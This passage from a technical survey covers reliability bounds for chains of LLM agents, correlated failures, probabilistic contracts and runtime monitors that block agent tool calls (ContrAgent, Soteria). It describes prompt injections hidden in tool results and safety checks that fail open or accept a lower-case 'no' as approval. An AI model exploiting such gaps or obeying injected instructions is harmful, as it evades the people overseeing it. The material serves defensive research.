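Testing stages separately takes fewer runs when the shop uses the same stages in many combinations. The ten robot skills of Zhang and colleagues can form 5,040 different sequences of four, and testing every sequence 59 times would take almost 300,000 complete runs. For a success probability of 0.95 on any sequence, each skill needs about 0.987. Running each skill 414 times without a failure would establish this for all ten together with 95% confidence, and would take 4,140 short runs in total. These results apply to whole sequences only if every skill leaves the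 scene in a state that the next one can handle, and if each skill's success probability holds from all such states.

*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) points out that earlier work on combining learned skills assumed that the skills never change. If one of five equally long stages gets a new model, retesting it takes 459 runs of that stage, which is as many steps as about 92 complete runs. For a single job, 59 new complete runs take fewer steps. If two or more jobs use the stage, retesting it alone takes fewer steps than retesting every job.

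It also helps if some stages don't need testing. Suppose three of the five stages are ordinary code that the shop can prove correct. The other two then need a success probability of only about 0.975 each, and showing that at 97.5% confidence takes 146 runs per stage.

Some complete runs are too slow or risky to repeat 59 times, for example if the last stage has to wait several days for a bank's reversal period to end. A separate test can start that stage from a prepared state, and it can also concentrate on rare cases. If 2% of refunds had new reference numbers, 59 complete runs would include only about one, but a tester could start the bookkeeping agent from 59 such refunds and see about half fail.

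## Outcomes that must hold together and failures that share a cause

The bookkeeping agent starts only after a successful refund, and its level of 0.98 holds from every state in which it can start, so the shop could multiply that level by the refund agent's. But many goals run side by side. Suppose an open request also activates a second goal, which requires that the customer receive a correct email about the refund within the same 4 steps, with probability 0.98. The shop has measured each success rate separately, over all requests, and now wants to promise both outcomes.

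### Bounds from the separate levels

Refunds fail on 5% of requests and emails on 2%. If no request ever suffers both failures, 7% of requests go wrong and both outcomes hold with probability 0.93. If every request with a failed email also has a failed refund, only 5% go wrong and the probability is 0.95. Nothing outside this range is possible. For n outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives the Fréchet bounds:

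max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

Some pattern of failures attains each bound, so tightening either one requires knowing how often the failures coincide. If 0.95 and 0.98 are only minimums, the shop can still promise 0.93, but the true probability may be above 0.95 because the agents may do better than promised.

The lower bound is another form of the union bound, so it too becomes useless for long lists of unreliable goals. The upper bound can rule out a design. If the shop needs both outcomes with probability 0.96, improving the emails alone won't meet that requirement, because the refunds must improve too.

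### Required outcomes, backups and retries

Failures often share a cause, such as an outage, a wrong customer record or a weakness of the language model behind both agents. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether the shop needs both outcomes or only one of them. For two outcomes at 0.95 each:

| | Failures never coincide | Independent failures | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
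| Both outcomes required | 0.90 | 0.9025 | 0.95 |
| One is a backup for the other | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.95 |

Each column adds up to 1.90 because P(both) + P(at least one) = p₁ + p₂, so any overlap between the failures raises the first row by as much as it lowers the second. The failure rate changes proportionally much more for a backup. Going from independent to fully shared failures roughly halves the failure rate of the required pair, from 9.75% to 5%, but multiplies the backup's by twenty, from 0.25% to 5%.

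Most causes are only partly shared. Suppose an outage stops both agents on 3% of requests, and otherwise each succeeds with probability 0.98, independently of the other. Each agent's overall level is then 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.951. Treating the outage separately gives

P(both) = 0.97 × 0.98² = 0.932

P(at least one) = 0.97 × (1 − 0.02²) = 0.970.

If the shop ignored the outage and treated the two overall levels as independent, it would calculate 0.904 and 0.998. The true value of the second figure cannot exceed 0.97, however many backup agents the shop adds, as long as they all use the same payment service.

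A retry is a backup by the same agent. If the first attempt fails with probability 0.05, and a retry after that failure fails with probability r, the overall success probability is 1 − 0.05r. This is 0.9975 if the attempts are independent (r = 0.05), 0.975 if half of the failures recur (r = 0.5), and 0.95 if they all do (r = 1). To promise a success probability of 0.99, the shop needs r to be at most 0.2. It can check this by rerunning failed requests in a test environment.

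A retry may add little. Most failures in the refund chain are wrong payments, which are final, so unlimited extra time raises the success probability only from 0.960 to 0.967. An independent second attempt would raise it to 0.998. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 58.3%. One independent retry would raise that to 83%, but even 20 tries per task completed only 71% of the tasks.

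### Agents that run on the same model

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what happens when several agents or checks use the same language model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) multiplies the levels of two agents and of the handoff between them, and warns that this product becomes "optimistic" if the agents share a model. Bensalem and colleagues write that assuming independence makes the bounds "pessimistic" in that case.

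Both papers count the system as successful only if every part succeeds, so the row for required outcomes applies and Bensalem and colleagues are right about the direction. Shared failures make the product too low, which is safe. Bhardwaj's warning would be right for a backup. Bensalem and colleagues confusingly say that assuming independence overestimates the "joint failure probability". It overestimates the probability that at least one part fails but underestimates the probability that they all fail.

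As a cautious alternative, Bhardwaj suggests the formula p_A + p_B · p_h − 1, where p_h is the level of the handoff. With both agents at 0.95 and the handoff at 0.98, this gives 0.881, compared with 0.884 for the full product. The formula still multiplies p_B by p_h, so it partly relies on the independence assumption. The Fréchet bound for all three levels is 0.88.

In the follow-up paper *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove that the probability of achieving two required outcomes together exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by exactly the covariance, a measure of how far the two successes tend to occur together. The probability that both fail exceeds the product of the separate failure probabilities by the same amount. When the covariance is positive, designers who assume independence therefore overestimate how much a backup helps.

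They also measured the effect. Two copies of Mistral Small 24B worked on 6,000 retail and finance tasks, with the first agent handing its work to the second, and ordinary code scored the results. The first agent failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. Their counts give these success rates:

| | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| At least one agent succeeds | 85.4% | 63.7% |

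The second agent alone succeeded on 62.9% of tasks. If one success were enough, running both copies would add less than one percentage point to the success rate. When at least one copy failed a task, both failed 90% of the time. With Gemma 3 12B as the second agent, that rate fell to 79%, and using both agents added almost four points to the better one's success rate. When the models differed, whether they came from the same company made no consistent difference.

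The shared model is only part of the reason the failures overlap. In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can also ruin the second agent's input. In a smaller test, Grok 4.5 was the first agent and failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, and the second agent failed on all 33. Some tasks may also be hard for every model. But copies of the same model that never saw each other's work still failed together on about 84% of the tasks where either failed, so passed-on mistakes can't explain all of the overlap. Failures of agents that succeed 95% of the time could overlap much more or less than these did.

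With three or more required outcomes, multiplying their individual probabilities can overestimate the chance that all of them occur, even if every pair tends to occur together. Suppose each of three agents succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 37% of the time, slightly more than the 36% expected from independence. All three could still succeed together only 14% of the time, while the product of their success rates is 21.6%.

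### Outcomes that compete

Sometimes one success makes another less likely. Suppose two customers each want to exchange a faulty jacket for the last one in stock, and each has a 0.5 chance of getting it. The probability that both succeed is 0, and the probability that at least one does is 1. Treating the outcomes as independent would give 0.25 and 0.75. Requests can also compete for an agent's time, since working on one can make another late.

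If two outcomes each have a probability of 0.95, competition between them can lower their joint probability only from 0.9025 to 0.90, so the product is a good approximation. The approximation is much worse when the outcomes are unreliable or there are many of them. If the shop doesn't know whether its goals compete, the lower Fréchet bound is the safe choice.

### Probabilistic contracts

A contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about one component. Manufacturers of cars and aircraft buy many components from suppliers, and they would like to calculate a whole system's reliability from what each supplier promises. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, developed a theory for this. Some of a component's inputs are random, with probabilities written into the contract, and the others are left open. The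 theory has three main relations:

- **Satisfaction.** A component satisfies a contract with level β if, with probability at least β over the random inputs, it meets "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds", whatever the open inputs do.
- **Composition.** Two components with levels β₁ and β₂ together satisfy the combined contract with level β₁ × β₂. The combined contract promises both guarantees, and one component's guarantee can supply part of what the other assumes.
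- **Refinement.** One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. It can also do so with a level γ, the probability that a run which meets the first contract meets the second as well. A component with level β for the first contract then has level β × γ for the second.

For example, suppose a verification component has level 0.97 and a payment component has level 0.98. Together they satisfy "if the customer records are accurate, the right customer gets the money" with level 0.9506. The shop then discovers that 1% of its records are wrong, so it wants a contract without that assumption. When a record is wrong, the old contract counts as met even if the right customer doesn't get the money. In the worst case, such requests make up one percentage point of the 95.06% and all fail the new contract, which therefore has level 0.9406. The refinement level γ is 0.9406 / 0.9506,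 or about 0.989. Delahaye and Caillaud use a similar example, in which designers first assume that a fault never occurs and later learn that it can. The designers keep the two components and their contracts, and only have to calculate γ.

Multiplying the levels in a composition is valid because the two components' random inputs are separate and independent. The theory doesn't define composition for contracts that share a random input. If verification and payment depend on the same network, the shop can make "the network is up" an assumption of both contracts, multiply the remaining levels, and account for network failures once at the end. A shared language model is harder to handle because nobody can list its weaknesses as an input.

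*Probabilistic Contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) also covers availability, the share of time a system works. It reduces checking satisfaction and refinement to standard verification problems. The 2008 report left out availability because two components must work at the same time. Two services that are each up 95% of the time may both be up only 90% of the time.

In the contracts of Hampus and Nyberg, the guarantee must hold with probability at least p, given the assumption. One of their examples requires that the probability of a system reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours be less than 0.05. Delahaye and Caillaud put all the randomness in the inputs, while Hampus and Nyberg describe components that behave randomly themselves, which better suits an agent that samples its replies. Hampus and Nyberg's *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* lists machine learning and human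 behavior among the sources of randomness that such a theory has to handle. The refund requirement fits this form, with accurate records as the assumption, G(R → F≤4 D) for a single request as the guarantee, and p = 0.95.

### The three-layer architecture

Bensalem and colleagues propose three successive checks for a care robot, each with a contract of this kind. In their example, a caregiver tells the robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone who is resting.

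- **The user layer** checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- **The operational layer** checks the surroundings with sensor data. It blocks the visit to room 15 because of a medical procedure there, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
- **The functional layer** stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

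Information also flows back. If furniture blocks the way in room 18, the functional layer reports this to the operational layer, and the user layer can request a new plan.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that safety requires at least three layers because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. The point about timing is convincing, since checking a plan can't show what will be happening in room 15 an hour later. The claim about the number of layers is weaker because, in their proof, they count a single program that makes the three checks in order as a three-layer system with hidden boundaries, which rules it out as a counterexample. For a refund agent, the corresponding checks could cover the request and the shop's policy, then the state of the payment service, and finally the amount and account in the payment.

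The robot is safe if all three layers meet their guarantees, which they do with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F. Bensalem and colleagues give four expressions for the probability that the robot is safe:

- **B1:** max(0, p_U + p_O + p_F − 2)
- **B2:** p_U + p_O + p_F − 2, plus the probability that each pair of layers fails together
- **B3:** 1 − P(at least one layer fails)
- **B4:** p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

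B1 is the lower Fréchet bound. B3 and B4 are exact. In B4, p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer succeeds given that the user layer has, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional layer succeeds given that both others have. These probabilities can exceed p_O and p_F if the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later.

B2 is an upper bound, although Bensalem and colleagues present it as a lower bound. The exact formula also subtracts the probability that all three layers fail together. B2 omits this term, so it can never be below the true value. For example, suppose all three layers fail together with probability 0.05 and never fail otherwise. The robot is then safe with probability 0.95. The first part of B2 is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85, and the three pairs add 0.05 each, so B2 is 1.00.

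Their numerical example shows the problem. With levels of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 and a 0.02 probability that any given pair fails together, B2 is 0.830, which is above the exact B3 value of 0.826. They nevertheless recommend B2 as a conservative minimum and call it valid until it reaches 1. The example also gives B4 as 0.857, although B3 and B4 are both exact and should agree. The two values differ because they are based on incompatible estimates. The conditional probabilities used for B4 imply that the user and operational layers fail together 4.3% of the time, while B3 assumes 2%.

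They also say that strengthening one layer can't make up for a weakness in another, but it can when the weakness is small. If p_O falls from 0.90 to 0.88, raising p_U from 0.95 to 0.97 restores B1 to 0.77. But if p_O falls to 0.75, the probability that the whole system is safe can't exceed 0.75, however good the other layers are.

They list three open problems:

1. **Estimating the probabilities.** Apart from the dependence between the steps of a trace, the uncertainty grows with each added layer, and layers that use the same language model can fail together. Using different models may help only partly, because their training data overlap.
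2. **Changing conditions.** An ordinary contract promises nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues want contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the violation. That requires a way to measure how far apart two behaviors are, which exists for times and physical signals but not for the meaning of a plan.
3. **Several agents.** The user layer checks instructions from one person, but other agents can send misleading messages. A further layer would have to trace each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it.

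### A valid bound from pairs of failures

Data on pairs of failures can still improve the Fréchet bound. In 1976 David Hunter published a bound that uses only some of the pairs. Draw each failure as a point, and connect the points with lines that form no closed loop. If Fᵢ is the event that outcome i fails, then

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − Σ P(Fᵢ) + Σ P(Fᵢ and Fⱼ),

where the last sum includes only the connected pairs. To see why this works, take a run with m failures, where m is at least 1. The first sum counts the run m times. The lines between those m points number at most m − 1, because there is no loop, so the second sum gives back at most m − 1. The run therefore still counts as a failure at least once. The best choice of lines is the one with the largest total overlap. For three outcomes, this means using the two largest of the three overlaps.

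When all three layers fail together with probability 0.05, Hunter's bound is 0.85 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.95, which is the exact value. For the robot's levels of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 with overlaps of 0.02, the bound is 0.77 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.81, a valid lower bound on the exact value of 0.826.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compute the best lower bound on the probability that all agents succeed, given any set of measurements. For four agents, there are 16 combinations of success and failure. A linear program finds the probabilities for these combinations that make it least likely that all four succeed, while still matching the measured success rates of single agents, pairs and possibly triples. The method also allows for sampling error.

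They applied the method to 717 tasks on which they had scored four copies of one model. Data on single agents and pairs supported a guarantee of only a 0.246 probability or higher that all four succeed. Adding data on triples raised this to 0.412. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks, and counting those joint successes directly supports a guarantee of about 0.50. The method is therefore useful mainly when nobody has tested all the agents on the same tasks.

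Filling the gap with an assumed pattern of dependence is risky. Suppose each of three agents succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. All three could succeed together anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5% of the time. A common statistical model based on the bell curve gives 39.2%. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a case in which the true rate was 33.0% and calculated 95% lower bounds from the fitted model. Only 36% of these bounds were at or below the true rate with 250 runs, and only 1% were with 2,000 runs. More data made the bounds worse because they approached the model's 39.2% instead of the true 33.0%.

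### Obstacles in KAOS models

KAOS, the requirements method that splits goals into subgoals, can also describe obstacles, which are conditions that stop the system from reaching a goal. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde added probabilities to obstacles in 2013. *Experiential probabilistic assessment of cloud services* (Fahmideh, Beydoun and Low, 2020) uses Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's rules to assess a company's plan to move its data to Amazon S3, an online storage service.

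Each goal has a required degree of satisfaction, which corresponds to the guarantee level p. The analyst estimates the probabilities of the smallest obstacles and passes them upwards:

1. **"And" refinement.** An obstacle O occurs only if all its sub-obstacles do. Its probability is the product of theirs, times the probability that together they cause O.
2. **"Or" refinement.** Any one sub-obstacle Sᵢ can cause O, so P(O) = 1 − Π (1 − P(Sᵢ) · P(O | Sᵢ)), where Π means the product over all the sub-obstacles.
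3. **From obstacles to a goal.** The goal survives with probability Π (1 − P(Oᵢ) · P(goal fails | Oᵢ)).
4. **From subgoals to a parent goal.** The analyst takes each combination of met and missed subgoals, multiplies its probability by the probability that the parent goal holds in that case, and adds up the results.

The difference between a goal's required degree and its estimated probability shows how serious the shortfall is.

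One of the company's goals is to upload a terabyte of data within 24 hours, with a required degree of 0.90. Distance from the servers is an obstacle with probability 0.04. Variable performance is another obstacle, and its "and" refinement has two sub-obstacles, slow uploads (probability 0.2) and low writing speed (0.1). If these two together cause variable performance 95% of the time, its probability is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019. If each obstacle defeats the goal whenever it occurs, the estimate for the goal is 0.981 × 0.96 = 0.942, which is above the required 0.90.

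The first three rules multiply probabilities as if the obstacles were independent, but heavy server load could cause both slow uploads and low writing speed. If low writing speed occurs only when uploads are slow, the two occur together 10% of the time instead of 2%. The obstacle's probability is then 0.095, and the estimate for the goal falls to 0.869, below the required 0.90. With an "and" refinement of obstacles, the goal is safe as long as at least one sub-obstacle does not occur, so shared causes make the estimate too optimistic. With an "or" refinement, or several obstacles to one goal, the system has to avoid every obstacle, so shared causes make the estimate too pessimistic.

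The fourth rule can account for dependence if the analyst knows how often each combination of subgoals occurs. The required degrees in the example also conflict. The upload goal is one of two subgoals of "improved response time", whose required degree is 0.95. Even if the other subgoal never fails, the estimate for the parent is only 0.942. If the parent needs both subgoals, requiring only 0.90 of one of them can't guarantee 0.95 for the parent.

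In *Modeling and Reasoning about Uncertainty in Goal Models*, Liaskos, Khan and Mylopoulos let the probabilities of a task's results depend on earlier events. In their example, a researcher needs approval for travel costs, and a committee is more likely to approve a paper application than an online one. Their method treats the goal model as an MDP and looks for the best policy. The probabilities can also depend on facts about the surroundings, such as whether the university is closed. In the storage example, an analyst could add "the servers are under heavy load" as such a fact and estimate each obstacle's probability with and without it. The model would then include the shared cause, but the analyst would have to identify that cause first.

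## Blocking actions that would break a condition

The probabilities so far are for an agent that runs without interruption. The shop can put a monitor between the agent and its tools. This program reads the trace as it grows and blocks any action that would break a condition. It can reliably prevent payments before verification, but it can't make the agent issue a refund, which is the outcome the shop wants.

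### What a monitor can enforce by stopping actions

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. For example, a rule might forbid a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The monitor for this rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second state it halts the program at the first attempt to send.

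The monitor has to decide from the finite trace so far, without knowing what the program would do next, so it can enforce only safety properties. If a trace violates a safety property, it does so by some finite point, and nothing that happens afterward can repair the violation. For example, "no payment before verification" is a safety property because once the agent has paid an unverified request, no later action can change that.

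The refund requirement is a safety property because it has a deadline. F≤4 D has permanently failed once four steps pass without D. Without the deadline, "the customer eventually gets the refund" is not a safety property. No finite trace can prove a violation, since the refund could always arrive later.

Blocking still can't enforce the deadline. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In one example, a delivery must follow every request within three time units. A tick of the clock breaks this rule, and no monitor can stop the clock. But a monitor can enforce a rule against logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login that would break the rule.

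If the monitor counts only the agent's own actions as steps, halting the agent also stops the count. The monitor then never detects that the deadline has passed, and the customer never gets the money. A deadline meant for customers should therefore be measured in clock time.

The monitor also can't enforce the guarantee level p, because p concerns all the runs the agent might produce and the monitor observes only one. A single late refund, for example, doesn't violate "with probability at least 0.95". Blocking can still change the probability. Suppose the monitor blocks every payment attempted before verification. In the refund chain, the 2% of attempts that went from R straight to W now stay in R. If the agent then continues as it would after a timeout, the probability of a refund within four steps rises from 0.960 to 0.980. Wrong payments after verification still occur, because they don't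 break this rule.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished trace

A trace that breaks a formula now may satisfy it later, and the reverse. Monitors for finite traces therefore use four verdicts:

- **Permanently satisfied:** every continuation satisfies the formula.
- **Currently satisfied:** the trace satisfies the formula if it ends now, but some continuation would not.
- **Currently violated:** the trace violates the formula if it ends now, but some continuation would satisfy it.
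- **Permanently violated:** every continuation violates the formula.

The table applies the formulas to the trace R, R, V, R, V, D, starting from the first R. In this trace, the refund arrives one step late. G ¬W means no wrong payment ever occurs.

| Step | State | F≤4 D | F D | G ¬W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | currently violated | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 1 | R | currently violated | currently violated | currently satisfied |
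| 2 | V | currently violated | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 3 | R | currently violated | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 4 | V | permanently violated | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 5 | D | permanently violated | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |

Blocking is justified only when an action would permanently violate the condition. For F≤4 D, the permanent violation occurs at step 4, when the agent verifies the request for the second time. Blocking that verification would not help, because the action is harmless and the refund would still be missing. A monitor that had the refund chain as well as the formula could predict the failure at step 3, because no request goes from R to D in one step.

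G ¬W stays "currently satisfied" to the end because the formula alone doesn't rule out a wrong payment later. W also describes the result of a payment, so the monitor can read it only after the money has been sent. To prevent a wrong payment, the designer has to write a condition on the call itself, for example that the account number in the call matches the one on the order.

### Rules about tool calls

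Tools for monitoring language-model agents differ in how much of the trace their rules can cover. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, require the user to confirm the transfer. The language has no operators for order or time, so a programmer writing a rule about earlier steps must build the history into the check.

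*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has operators such as "before" and "after" and can look up facts in the tools' data. It can require that the agent identify a customer before opening an order, and that a refund go to the original payment method or a gift card. A solver checks each tool call as the language model generates it, and the model has to rewrite any call that would break a rule.

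ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, adds the distinction between the agent's duties and the environment's. Each contract has an assumption, which covers the environment's duties, and a guarantee, which covers the agent's. Both are LTLf formulas built from predicates that a program can test on each tool call without using a language model. Some predicates check single facts, such as whether the agent has called a certain tool or whether a result contains a certain text. Others compare numbers, such as the amount of a refund or the number of calls so far. The guarantee may use any predicate, but the assumption may use only predicates about things the environment determines, such as tool results and permissions.

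Let "verify" and "pay" mean that the agent calls the respective tool. The rule against paying first is then

(¬pay U verify) ∨ G ¬pay,

so either the agent makes no payment until it has called the verification tool, or it never pays at all. This version is still too weak, because a verification call that returned "invalid" would also unlock the payment. The designer has to refer to the tool's result as well as to the call.

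A language model can draft such formulas from a policy document. ContrAgent translates each one back into ordinary language so a person can review it, then turns the assumption and the guarantee into automata. Three states are enough for the payment rule: "not verified", "verified" and "broken". In practice, the program stores only the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied, rather than building the whole automaton. It updates that part after each action, so the time each check takes doesn't grow with the length of the trace.

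Before a tool runs, the monitor provisionally adds the proposed call to the trace. If the call would make the guarantee fail permanently while the assumption could still hold, the monitor removes the call and returns the rule it broke and, where possible, what the agent should do first. If the assumption has failed permanently, the agent is no longer at fault under that contract.

ContrAgent can also push an agent to take a required action. For example, if a contract requires the agent's next action after a payment to be notifying the customer, the monitor rejects any other action, though the agent can still do nothing. If the contract allows the notice at any later time, ContrAgent reminds the agent before the session ends and records a failure if the agent never sends it.

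The same automata can check recorded traces. If the assumption holds and the guarantee is a safety property, a recorded trace fails exactly when live monitoring would have found a violation. For "eventually" guarantees, only the complete trace can show a failure.

### ContrAgent on four benchmarks

SOPBench tests whether agents follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service, including banking and healthcare. Some tasks have a goal that the procedure permits and others a goal that it forbids. Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks per area:

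| Setup | Permitted goals reached | Forbidden goals prevented | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The judging model prevented as many forbidden goals as ContrAgent, but it also prevented most of the permitted ones. The prompted agent had particular trouble following long procedures. With ten or more constraints, it reached 18% of permitted goals, while the agent with ContrAgent reached all of them. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting prevented only 45% of forbidden goals, while ContrAgent still prevented 98%. Each ContrAgent check took about 0.1 milliseconds.

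These results depend on how much the contracts cover. When Xiao and colleagues replayed SOPBench runs from 23 models, the contracts caught about 75% of the 5,435 unsafe runs. Nearly all the misses occurred because the contracts lacked the relevant rule, not because a tool call was misread. The false alarm rate on safe runs stayed below 1% for 19 of the models.

AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in the text that tools return. Across recorded runs from 22 models, ContrAgent lowered the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. For GPT-4o under the main attack, the rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 72.6%. A competing defence, in which a language model removes unneeded tools, lowered the rate further, to 6.8%, with the same share of tasks completed. However, it took about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 for ContrAgent.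 A second version of ContrAgent got the rate below 1%, but its contracts came from the same attacks it was tested on.

The AgentDojo result also somewhat overstates how well ContrAgent would work in a shop, because ContrAgent took the list of legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a shop has no such list for a new request. The runs were recordings, so nobody knows what the agents would have done after a block.

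The other two benchmarks test ContrAgent as a judge of finished runs. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe, and it flagged 87% of the unsafe records. Its combined score (F1) was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases, scored higher.

On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four runs on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area. When the runs also had to comply with every contract, the figure was 0% in all three areas. Most of this drop came from one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. A violation count therefore needs weights, or at least a list of the rules broken, for a shop to identify which agents are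 dangerous and which only break minor rules.

### Checking a plan before the first action

A monitor sees one action at a time, so it may let an agent walk into a position from which no permitted action leads to the goal. Soteria, the system that He and colleagues published in November 2026, addresses this by verifying a whole plan before any tool runs:

1. Each tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. Further rules cover sequences of calls, for example that a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the reservation.
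2. A language model writes a plan as a set of states, with a tool call and a condition on each route from one state to the next. It can insert ready-made plans for standard procedures, which have their own pre- and postconditions.
3. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every route complies with the policy. If a check fails, the model tries to repair the plan.
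4. During the run, a monitor checks each call against the same rules, since the agent may depart from the plan or some rules may remain unproved. After a block, the agent can look at the plan for another route.

In one example, a plan looks up a reservation, checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. The policy also requires a check that no flight on the reservation has departed. The plan omits this check, so Dafny rejects it before the agent cancels anything.

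Verification can also cover actions that an agent must take later. If an agent must read a file back after writing it, Dafny can check that every successful path through the plan includes that read. A monitor that only blocks calls can't make the agent read the file.

The proof relies on the tools' postconditions, so Soteria aborts the run if a result violates one. For a refund, that could happen when the payment service times out after the bank has sent the money. Aborting prevents further mistakes, but someone still has to find out whether the customer has been paid.

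He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. No run broke a rule, while the best competing system complied in 93% of runs. The comparison included AgentSpec but not Agent-C. Full compliance is unsurprising, since the monitor enforces the same rules that the evaluation checks. The gain in completed tasks is better evidence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, agents using Soteria completed 70% of airline tasks within the rules, compared with 30% for the best alternative.

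It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the verified plans. The researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks and counted the tasks completed within the rules:

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 32% |
| Plus verification | 46% | 32% |
| Plus ready-made plans for procedures | 50% | 38% |
| Plus the monitor | 60% | 62% |

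The monitor made the largest difference for both models. Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of tasks with or without the monitor, so the monitor mainly replaced completions that broke rules with ones that didn't. The test never used the monitor without verified plans, so it can't show how much the plans helped agents recover from blocked actions.

Planning also costs money, because Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without any checks.

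### Conditions that programs leave unchecked

Few agents in use have anything like these monitors. In their October 2026 study of language-model calls, Weng and colleagues also sorted the constraints around each call into three levels of assurance:

- **Stated in the prompt.** The program asks the model to comply and never checks. The constraint fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's text.
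- **Checked by code.** The program tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one. The constraint fails only if the check has a bug.
- **Made impossible.** The model has no means of breaking the constraint, for example because the program never offers it the payment tool.

Of the 5,017 constraints in the programs, code checked 70.5%, and the design made another 7.6% impossible to violate. The remaining 22% were only in the prompt.

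These figures don't measure whether the programs had all the constraints they needed. To check this, one language model listed the constraints each call needed, using a description of the call's purpose but not the code. A second model listed the constraints in the code without access to the first list, and a third compared the two lists. The programs fully met only 37% of the 2,699 needed constraints. They partly met another 39%, usually because a check covered some values or paths and missed others. The code had no counterpart for 15%. For the rest, the code's constraint was too weak or applied too late, or the program allowed something that contradicted the needed constraint.

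Code checked something both before and after 82% of the calls, yet conditions on the model's reply had the highest failure rate, at 72%. Programs often checked a reply's format but not whether the action in it was permissible. STORM, a system that writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lower-case "no" counts as approval.

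A check can also approve an action when the check itself malfunctions. Gemini CLI, a programming agent, has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the call. For refunds, the safer default is to withhold the payment, although a broken check would then stop every refund.

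Weng and colleagues judged 17% of the gaps exploitable and traced the most relevant ones to 60 underlying faults. They triggered 38 of these faults, and in all 38 cases a change to the code stopped the original attack.

### The effect on completed tasks

A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than necessary also enforces the necessary one. Schneider points out that the strictest rule, which forbids every execution, therefore enforces every other safety rule. A refund agent under that rule would avoid paying the wrong person by issuing no refunds at all.

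Rules that are reasonable separately can have the same effect together. Suppose one contract requires the agent to notify the customer immediately after a payment, and another forbids the notice until the agent has checked, after paying, that the money has left the bank. Once the agent has paid, the first contract blocks the check and the second blocks the notice. These contracts pass ContrAgent's test of whether all contracts can hold together, because a trace in which the agent never pays satisfies both. Soteria's check that a plan can't get stuck targets this kind of problem.

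The share of tasks completed within the rules is therefore a better measure than the number of blocked actions. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured it on τ-bench for two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The same model planned, acted and judged its own proposed actions against the policy. The table compares their results with those for Claude Opus 4.6 under Soteria:

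| Study | Model and tasks | Completed without blocking (within the rules) | Completed with blocking (within the rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% (52.0%) | 88.0% (88.0%) |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% (46.5%) | 90.4% (90.4%) |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, office and file tasks | 30.2% (11.6%) | 18.6% (18.6%) |
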